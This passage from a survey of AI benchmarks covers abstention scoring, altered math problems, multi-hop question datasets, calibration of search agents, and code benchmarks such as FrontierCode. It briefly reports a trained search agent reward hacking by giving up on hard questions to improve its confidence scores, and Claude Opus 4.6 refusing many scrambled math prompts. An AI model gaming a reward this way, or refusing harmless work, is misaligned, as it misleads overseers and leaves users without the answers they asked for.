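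Scoring a model at a range of thresholds shows when it is worth consulting. A model scores above zero only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds the threshold. For Claude Fable 5.2 that share is about 87% on *AA-Omniscience*, so the model would score about 43 with a penalty of 3 and about −29 with a penalty of 9. A user who needs to be 90% sure would therefore be better off with no answer than with the model's, at least if it behaves as it did under the benchmark's prompt.

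These calculations apply new penalties to old answers, and a model told beforehand that a wrong answer loses 9 points might abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues' open rubric tests this directly, but the tester has to run the benchmark again for each penalty. The extra runs seem worthwhile where mistakes have serious consequences, because they measure whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

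Ravikumar also wants the abstention rate reported next to accuracy, and separately for each subject and language. A model might abstain more often in Swahili because it can answer fewer questions correctly in that language, or because it declines questions it could have answered. A tester can distinguish these cases by comparing accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty. Ravikumar adds calibration measures such as the Brier score for the answers a model gives, but warns that a model will tend to look better calibrated if it answers only easy questions.

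The proposal covers only tasks with a single, definite answer. Ravikumar leaves open how to score abstention when an agent commits to an action over several steps. An agent that stops halfway through changing a customer's booking has avoided a wrong final answer, but may already have cancelled the old flight.

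## Mathematics problems, repeated and altered

Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem produces a new problem of about the same difficulty, and its answer can still be calculated. This doesn't work for a factual question, such as where David Hibbett took his first degree, because changing a detail leaves the answer unknown. A program can mark each reply to a mathematics problem by comparing one number with the answer key, so the only significant expense in asking a problem dozens of times is running the model.

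### The main problem sets

| Set | Problems | Level |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (2021) | 7,473 for training, 1,319 for testing | School arithmetic in a few steps |
| MATH (2021) | 12,500 | High-school competitions, in five levels of difficulty |
| MATH-500 | 500 of MATH's test problems | The same |
| AIME | 30 a year | A US competition for strong high-school students |

In one GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the model must calculate how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess almost never succeeds.

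All of these sets are now saturated or close to it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that top models scored above 95% on GSM8K in June 2024. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) describe the best models in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* as approaching saturation on GSM8K, MATH and AIME. Artificial Analysis dropped AIME 2025 from version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. By then GPT-5.2 had scored 96.88% on AIME 2025 (*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*), or about one mistake per attempt at all 30 problems.

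Testers can still use these sets to check whether a model gets the same problem right in every wording and on every run.

### An altered problem worked by hand

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. In one of their problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. If he picks x kiwis on Friday and y on Saturday, the total is x + y + 2x = 3x + y.

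| Version | Right answer |
|---|---|
| x = 44, y = 58 | 3 × 44 + 58 = 190 |
| Oliver becomes Amina | 190 |
| x = 31, y = 46 | 3 × 31 + 46 = 139 |
| Five of Sunday's 88 kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 190 |
| Oliver then gives half of the kiwis away | 95 |

The first four versions need the same reasoning, so a robust model should do equally well on all of them. The last one adds a step, so a lower score on it would not be evidence of poor robustness. On the version with the smaller kiwis, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

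### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh and colleagues, who worked mostly at Apple, made templates from 100 GSM8K test problems and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models. These are some of the average scores, in percent:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
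| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered models' accuracy more than changing the names did, and adding irrelevant details lowered it far more than either. The researchers hypothesised that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

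Two replies examined the smaller drop, which came from changing names and numbers. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that much of it could be due to chance. On 100 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. In their tests, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered problems, and one did significantly better.

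They also found that the altered problems could be harder. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals from 100 to 500. They estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone, compared with its overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimate was 0.8 points. Their tests still showed a drop from irrelevant details for every model.

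Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their statistical model accounted for which altered problems came from the same original. Eight models' scores changed significantly, and allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of them. Gemma 2 9B was one of the eight, although its 8-point drop had not been significant in the earlier reply. With only 100 original problems, a drop that size is hard to tell from chance, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that a model is robust.

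In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that averages are the wrong measure, because someone who understands a problem should solve every renamed version of it, and someone who doesn't should fail them all. They expect a true reasoner to behave like Agent B, and Gemma 2 9B did not, even when only the names changed. Looking at each problem separately does seem the better test of robustness, because an average can stay level while a model gains some problems and loses others. But inconsistent answers fall well short of showing that models cannot reason, since a person who can reason may still sometimes forget to carry a digit.

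### Fresh problems of the same kind

Models might also do worse on altered problems because they had seen the originals, and perhaps the answers, in training. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by people without help from a language model. The team matched the new set to GSM8K on the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set was no harder.

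The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored about the same on both. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Leaked questions had inflated some scores but did not account for most of what the models could do.

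*MATH-Perturb* (2025) reports similar evidence for MATH. Simple changes to the problems slightly lowered most models' scores, mainly on problems from MATH's training set. If the changes had only made the problems harder, scores should have dropped about as much on problems from the test set.

### Altered problems and newer models

Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a thousand pairs of original and altered GSM-Symbolic problems in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*. Accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the altered versions. The model solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the altered version in 5, though some of those 23 differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Writing code did not make the model more robust.

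The large drop from irrelevant details has not held up as well. Apple did not release those problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, an online post about tests run in March 2026, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost the same drop as models had in 2024. But many of the added details were ambiguous. One was that a review had changed three of a player's baskets from 3-pointers to 2-pointers, which could well affect his total. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 details irrelevant, and on those the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

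GPT-4o was also in the 2024 study, so progress since then can't be the whole explanation. Ambiguous wording probably caused part of the original drop. However, a second model that checked the details would have kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and a language model may filter out the details that mislead language models. Some of the 2024 mistakes were plain errors. One problem was to find what Liam should pay now for $291 of school supplies, with the added detail that prices had been 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

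Results on competition problems are less conclusive. Golikov and colleagues scrambled the text of AIME 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word, and told the models how to unscramble it. On average, scores fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 54% for the worst open model. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts, so its score doesn't measure its mathematical ability. The test is also harsher than rewording the problems, because the models had to do the extra work of unscrambling the text, and any reply that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens counted as wrong.

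*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes ongoing work to write templates for olympiad problems. On one problem, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 100% to 60% after rewording. The researchers chose such cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the failure is. Their competition asks entrants to predict, from a model's internal workings, whether it will still solve most altered versions of a problem it has solved. In an early trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, a predictor based on the model's internal confidence signals was right 69% of the time (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Confidence may therefore contain some information about robustness as well as correctness.

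### Repeating each problem

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, left the problems alone and ran each one 48 times. Their measure, G-Pass@k, is the chance that at least a share τ of k runs succeed. If n runs of a problem produce c successes, the estimate is

G-Pass@k = Σ C(c, j) × C(n−c, k−j) / C(n, k),

where j runs from τk, rounded up, to k. The tester then averages over problems. Setting τ to 1 gives pass^k, and bringing it close to zero gives pass@k. For the agent that succeeded in eight of ten runs, the chance of five successes out of five was 22%. The chance of at least four out of five is (140 + 56)/252, or 78%, so allowing one failure changes the result enormously.

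These are results for k = 16 on problems from AIME 2024, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary score | At least 8 of 16 right | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 44.4 | 41.0 | 28.6 | 8.1 |
| o1-mini | 60.3 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 15.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.2 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 31.3 |

o1-mini got all 16 attempts right on 15.6% of the problems. That figure would be only 0.03% if it had the same 60.3% chance on every problem, like Agent A, and 60.3% if it behaved like Agent B. It could usually solve about half of the problems, but it solved few of them every time. DeepSeek R1 was the steadiest model on Liu and colleagues' new problem set, where its score fell from 81.1% to 69.5%.

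All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, but the method should still work on problem sets that have become too easy for ordinary scoring. GPT-5.2 averages 96.88% on AIME 2025. With that average, its rate of 16 successes in a row could be anywhere from 60% to 97%. Two models with the same average could therefore differ greatly in consistency, and the index that dropped AIME would not have shown the difference. However, one year's AIME has only 30 problems, and repeating them more times can't make up for that.

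### Whether longer reasoning improves confidence

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought, often with checks and second attempts, before they answer. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of them with ordinary models built on the same base. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model's stated confidence was better on all of their measures: ECE, Brier score and AUROC. These are three of the pairs on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro:

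| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.170 → 0.121 | 0.806 → 0.842 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.131 → 0.095 | 0.794 → 0.783 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 0.243 → 0.110 | 0.676 → 0.776 |

Reasoning models are also more accurate at mathematics, so their Brier scores exaggerate the gain in self-knowledge. The comparison is clearer on TriviaQA, where R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5 were about equally accurate (73% and 72%) but had ECEs of 0.042 and 0.129, respectively.

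Two of the three exceptions were GLM-4's higher AUROCs on mathematics, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model tended to state 95% confidence if the number it had calculated was among the options. If it wasn't, the model chose the nearest option and stated 85%. The options therefore exposed wrong calculations, which an AIME problem would not do. In the published results, two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures on every dataset. One set is probably a copying error, which would leave fewer than 36 real comparisons.

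Whether a reasoning model settles on an answer can be a strong sign of whether it is right. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports one model's results on AIME 2025, which came out after the model's training data ended. The model settled on an answer to 11 of the 30 problems and got all 11 right. It never settled on the other 19, which counted as wrong. A user could have told which problems it got right without asking how confident it was. On AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, the model was right 90% of the time when it settled.

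There is fairly good evidence that longer reasoning helps 2025 models of around 32 billion parameters, but little evidence that it helps the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reasons at length but was badly calibrated on *Humanity's Last Exam*, much of which is mathematics, so long reasoning evidently doesn't prevent overconfidence on very hard questions.

### Research mathematics and machine-checked proofs

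Research problems have no answer key. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, put the number of problems tried at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of the problems, but this isn't an accuracy score like those above, since some of the 372 results are partial and some of the other problems may be impossible to solve.

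OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. That percentage includes only errors found within a day. Judging how far to trust the rest requires a grader that can check a proof without knowing the result in advance.

With a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code of this kind, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

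A matching final answer is much weaker evidence of correct reasoning than a proof checked in Lean, a program that verifies each step. A model can reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, and the grader will mark it correct. Lean would reject a proof with a sign error in one of its steps, however plausible the rest looked. Many theorems also have no final number to match.

Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one the author meant. Suppose someone intends to prove a fact about whole numbers above 3 but mistypes the condition as "above 5 and below 3". No number meets that condition, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean accepts a proof of it. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

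A proof checker also makes pass@k matter more than pass^k, because pass@k assumes a perfect verifier, and Lean comes very close to being one when the theorem is stated correctly. A model that proves a theorem once in a hundred runs is then useful to anyone who has the compute for a hundred runs.

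## Questions that need several documents, and agents that search

Unlike most mathematics problems, questions about the world often don't contain everything needed to answer them, and an agent may have to look up one fact before it knows what to search for next. Multi-hop questions test whether it can do this. They also let a tester measure how well a model finds evidence separately from how well it combines that evidence. If the dataset includes the intermediate answers, the tester can see which step went wrong.

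### A two-hop question

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected 112,779 questions by showing crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia passages and asking for a question that needed both. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album *Apple*:

1. According to the passage on Mother Love Bone, its frontman Andrew Wood died days before *Apple* was due out.
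2. According to the passage on the album *Return to Olympus*, Wood had been the lead singer of Malfunkshun.

The answer is Malfunkshun, and Wood connects the two passages. An agent could fail to find the second passage, or find both and still answer "Mother Love Bone". HotpotQA labels the sentences that support each answer (five of the eight here), so a tester can check whether a model used the right evidence.

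In one of the dataset's two main settings, the model gets the two passages it needs mixed with eight distractors, which share words with the question but aren't needed. In the other, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues also tried giving their model only the needed text. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, so "President Barack Obama" scores 0.8 against "Barack Obama".

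| What the 2018 model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ten passages retrieved from all of Wikipedia | 34 |
| The two needed passages and eight distractors | 58 |
| The two needed passages only | 64 |
| The labelled sentences only | 67 |

Most of the avoidable loss came from failing to find the right passages. But even when given exactly the right sentences, the model scored well below the crowd workers' 91.

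Having to search lowered the model's F1 from 59 to 30 on bridge questions, but only from 55 to 51 on questions that compare two things. A comparison question usually names both things, so the model can search for both from the start.

### Shortcuts, and datasets built to prevent them

The Malfunkshun question is flawed because a model could guess the answer from the passage on *Return to Olympus* alone, without knowing anything about *Apple*. That passage mentions that Wood was later in Mother Love Bone and died in 1990.

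Yang and colleagues judged that about 6% of a sample of their questions needed only one passage, but the true share is probably much higher. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that used only single-hop reasoning and reached an F1 of 67, about as good as the best multi-hop models of the time. People who did not see all the necessary passages still answered over 80% of the questions.

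Shortcuts matter more for questions that need more steps. Suppose a model has a chance p of getting each step right, and a chance r of guessing the last step without the earlier ones. It gets all k steps right with probability p^k. If p is 0.8, that is 64% for two steps but only 41% for four, so a shortcut that works half the time is the better strategy for the four-step question. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to set a target for its dataset that r should be below p^k.

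"MuSiQue: Multihop Questions via Single-hop Question Composition" presents 24,814 questions, each made by chaining together two to four simpler ones. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" requires finding where he died (Belfast), where Belfast is (Northern Ireland) and what currency is used there (pound sterling). To remove shortcuts, the dataset excludes later steps that a trained model could usually solve without seeing the earlier answer. This filter kept 26.5% of the candidates for later steps. Each question comes with 20 passages, its sub-questions and their answers. If an agent answers "euro", a tester can ask the sub-questions one at a time to find out whether it placed Giles's death in the wrong city or Belfast in the wrong country.

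MuSiQue also has a version in which every question appears twice, once with enough evidence and once without. The model has to judge whether each copy has enough evidence, and it scores zero on the pair if it misjudges either. This tests whether the model abstains when the evidence is missing, which a closed-book test like *AA-Omniscience* cannot do.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 questions generated by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. Some questions leave out the intermediate step, such as one that asks for the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter without mentioning the father. Each question comes with the facts that link it to the answer, such as "7th Earl, father, 6th Earl". Using templates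 also makes the questions more predictable. A single-hop model solved about 80% of them, and the researchers put all of those in the training set to keep the test set hard.

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduces StrategyQA, a dataset of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that don't state the steps needed to answer them. Searching for "Aristotle laptop" is unlikely to help with the question in the title, so an agent has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. People answered 87% of the questions correctly, and the best system at the time about 66%. Since guessing gets about half right, a correct "no" is weak evidence of good reasoning. StrategyQA therefore lists the steps for each question and the Wikipedia paragraphs that support them.

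Models can also take a shortcut by answering from memory, and this has become easier as they have learned more facts. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answered 52% of HotpotQA questions without any passages, but only 21% of MuSiQue questions. A HotpotQA score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent searches unless the tester also reports the agent's closed-book score. Researchers still use these datasets. *ConRAG* (September 2026) uses MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) uses MuSiQue's sub-questions for training.

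### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests agents on the open web. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a question asks for a novel whose author once taught in a certain town and whose translator later won a certain prize. An agent could need hundreds of searches to find the book but might need only two to check a proposed title.

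*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that results from BrowseComp and another search benchmark both showed larger calibration errors in agents with tools than in models without them. This is surprising because an agent that searches can test a candidate answer against every clue before stating its confidence, which should help its calibration. Search also normally raises accuracy, and higher accuracy by itself lowered calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

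### Search, code and confidence in wrong answers

In January 2026 Xuan and colleagues tested whether all tools have this effect. They used one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three forms: without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with further training in using the tool. The tool was search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. They then averaged the stated confidence on the questions that all three forms got wrong.

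| Mean confidence in wrong answers | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search raised agents' confidence in wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The agent may then trust its answer more because it searched.

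That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because nobody ran the code interpreter on trivia or search on mathematics. With instructions alone, the interpreter also cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 4.4%, so some of the lost confidence may come from a small model struggling to use it.

The contrast is also smaller than the word "dichotomy" suggests. Code may reduce overconfidence, but after training with it, the model still had 87% to 89% confidence in its wrong answers, about as much as in its wrong HotpotQA answers without any tool. Its ECE on AIME 2024 was 0.692, almost the same as the trained search agent's 0.699 on HotpotQA. The study also tested only one model, with 3 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the much larger models that people use as agents in late 2026.

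### The same questions with the passages supplied

Evidence does not always make calibration worse. In May 2026 Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA both closed-book and with the passages in the prompt:

| | Closed-book | Passages supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.6% | 67.3% |
| ECE | 0.305 | 0.075 |
| AUROC | 0.841 | 0.759 |

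This doesn't contradict the findings about search, because the supplied passages always included the needed ones, so the model never had to judge whether a search had worked. Yu and colleagues also measured confidence by agreement among 16 samples rather than by asking the model how confident it was. They converted semantic entropy H into a confidence of e^(−H), which is 1 if every sample has the same meaning and 0.5 if the samples split evenly between two meanings. The version with passages also asked the model to reason step by step, so the passages may not explain the whole difference.

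Much of the improvement in ECE probably comes from accuracy, which nearly tripled. The model became slightly worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. The benefit also varied by dataset. With passages supplied, ECE was 0.157 on MuSiQue and 0.191 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Training agents to state honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues tried to fix overconfidence by changing the reward that an agent receives during training. An ordinary reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. They subtracted a Brier penalty, which Damani and colleagues had earlier used for single answers:

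reward = y − λ(q − y)²

Here y is the ordinary reward, q is the stated confidence, and λ is the weight of the penalty. They also designed a reward that keeps right and wrong answers apart:

right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q²

Under this rule, a right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. The rule rewards honest confidence only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. Otherwise, an agent with a chance p of being right gets its highest expected score by stating a confidence of β₁p/(β₁p + β₂(1 − p)), which differs from p unless p is 0 or 1.

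These are the HotpotQA results for the 3-billion-parameter search agent:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 27.4% | 0.699 | 0.599 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 24.3% | 0.148 | 0.902 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 28.5% | 0.329 | 0.651 |
| Separated reward | 29.2% | 0.286 | 0.688 |

The full Brier penalty gave by far the best confidence scores, but it cut accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 43.1% to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent found a way to score well without doing the task.

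The expected reward explains why that was tempting. An agent that states its true chance p of being right expects a reward of p − λp(1 − p), which is p² when λ is 1. Raising its chance on a hard question from zero to 10% therefore adds only 0.01 to its expected reward, while a wrong answer given with 0% confidence carries no penalty. With λ at 1/3, the same improvement adds 0.07, and under the separated reward it adds at least 0.10. The high AUROC is then less impressive, because an agent can easily recognise a wrong answer that it never tried to get right.

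The separated reward avoided this problem. It also lowered the mathematics agent's ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only to 0.573 on AIME 2024. A larger search agent, with 7 billion parameters, still had an ECE of 0.326 on HotpotQA, down from 0.424. These rewards reduce overconfidence in small agents, but a substantial amount remains.

### When to search again

A search agent can use its confidence to decide what to do next. For example, it might answer if it is at least 70% confident and search again if it isn't. In August 2026 Chhikara used a method called matched trajectory replay to test how recalibration changes such decisions.

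For each question, Chhikara prepared three batches of passages and recorded the model's answer and stated confidence before the first batch and after each one. Chhikara then ran a simple program over each recording twice, once with the raw confidence and once with confidence recalibrated by isotonic regression. The program committed to the model's current answer once confidence reached 70%, and otherwise requested the next batch. If confidence was still below 70% after the third batch, it gave no answer. The answers and passages were identical in both runs, so only the confidence figures could change the outcome.

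In this table, accuracy is the share of all questions that the agent answered correctly, so a withheld answer counts the same as a wrong one. Each cell gives the raw figure, then the recalibrated one, both in percent.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA answered | MuSiQue accuracy | MuSiQue answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 42.1 → 46.3 | 100 → 55.7 | 15.9 → 3.3 | 99.7 → 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.7 → 78.7 | 99.6 → 88.5 | 45.6 → 28.9 | 91.4 → 36.0 |
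| Qwen3-235B | 60.9 → 75.9 | 99.9 → 95.0 | 41.7 → 38.8 | 95.4 → 65.3 |

Recalibration lowered the models' confidence, so the agents searched more and answered fewer questions. Accuracy on the questions they answered rose in all six cases, by 16 to 41 points. Accuracy over all questions rose by up to 15 points on HotpotQA and fell by up to 17 on MuSiQue.

Whether the MuSiQue results are bad depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A 70% threshold makes sense if a wrong answer loses 7/3 points, by the formula for abstention given earlier. With that penalty, and none for searching, GPT-OSS-120B's score on MuSiQue rises from about −61 to +12 per 100 questions. If wrong answers had no penalty, the agent would have done better by reading all three batches and always answering, which made it right 61.7% of the time.

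Another part of the loss arose because Chhikara fitted the recalibration to answers that the models gave before seeing any passages, when high confidence was often misplaced. After three batches, high confidence was justified much more often. Mistral Small 4 then stated at least 90% confidence in 2,293 of 2,457 answers, and 79% of those were right, but recalibration cut their average confidence to 56%, below the threshold. Across all of Mistral's answers at that point, recalibration raised ECE from 0.154 to 0.230. An agent's confidence therefore needs recalibrating with examples from the same stage of a run.

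Even perfect calibration would not tell an agent whether to search again. Calibrated confidence describes only the current answer, while the value of another search depends on how much the chance of being right is likely to rise:

gain = (expected chance after searching − chance now) × value of a right answer − cost of the search

Suppose an agent is 50% confident in its answers to two questions. For the first, another search will probably find the missing passage and raise its chance of being correct to 90%. For the second, no page has the answer, so searching leaves the chance at 50%. The agent's confidence is correctly calibrated in both cases, but another search is worthwhile only for the first question.

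In Chhikara's set-up, for example, the first and third batches for HotpotQA each contained one needed passage, and the second contained only distractors. Mistral Small 4's accuracy was 66.6% if it always answered after one batch, 66.4% after two and 83.0% after three. The model's confidence after the first batch could not reveal that the second batch would be useless and the third would help a lot.

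On average, an extra batch turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time. A live agent could do better or worse, because it writes its own queries and can change them after a failed search. The study's batches were fixed in advance and included passages known to contain the evidence, so its results probably overstate how much a typical search helps.

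## Programming tasks checked by running the code

A grader compares a search agent's short answer with an answer key, but it can run the program that a coding agent writes. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. One agent's program might sort the list and take the last item, while another's goes through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far. The same tests can confirm that both programs work, even though they share hardly any text.

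Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include. A third program could start with zero as the largest number so far and replace it whenever a bigger one comes along. It passes every test whose list includes a positive number, but for a list of −4 and −1 it wrongly returns 0. If no test has a list of only negative numbers, the grader marks the program correct, and an agent that was 95% sure of it looks well calibrated instead of overconfident.

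### From short functions to large projects

| Benchmark | Tasks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (2021) | 164 short Python functions | About eight tests each |
| MBPP (2021) | 974 beginners' Python problems | Three tests each |
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 reported problems in 12 Python projects | The project's tests |
| LiveCodeBench (2024) | Recent contest problems, with more added over time | Tests for each problem |
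| SWE-bench Pro (2025) | 1,865 larger tasks in 41 projects | The project's tests |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (2026) | Changes to open-source projects, chosen by their maintainers | Tests and a maintainer's review criteria |

Chen and colleagues released HumanEval with their estimator for pass@k. The model receives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and writes the body of the function. MBPP is similar but easier, and both benchmarks are now saturated.

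HumanEval has about eight tests per problem, few enough for wrong programs to pass. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave it about 80 times as many tests, most of them generated by a program. Models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9% because the original tests had missed some of the errors. The same team later added tests to MBPP.

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contest sites and records when each one came out. Testers can then use only problems newer than a model's training data, so that the model is not tested on questions it saw in training.

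SWE-bench tests agents on whole projects rather than single functions. The agent receives a project's code and a user's report of a bug or missing feature, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to that code. The grader then runs tests that failed before the project's developers fixed the problem, and tests that already passed and should still pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened, though some faulty tests remain. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks.

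### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which every warning in a C++ project must go through a new function called LOG_WARNING. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code that sent the first line through the function and the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way. But if a developer later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its text, only the first line will go to the new place, so the benchmark rejects the patch.

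FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what would stop them from merging a change. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks limit which files the agent may change, and a language model assesses qualities such as readability. If the agent writes its own tests, the grader can run them on the original, broken code, where any test that detects the bug should fail.

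A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. The benchmark score is the average of these patch scores, not a merge rate. A benchmark score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of attempts met every blocking criterion. If those attempts scored 85% on average, their share would be about 54%.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has 43% more blocking criteria than the first version, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Some of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug that also exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix it in both places.

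| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | −26.5 |

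The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 11 points to 28.

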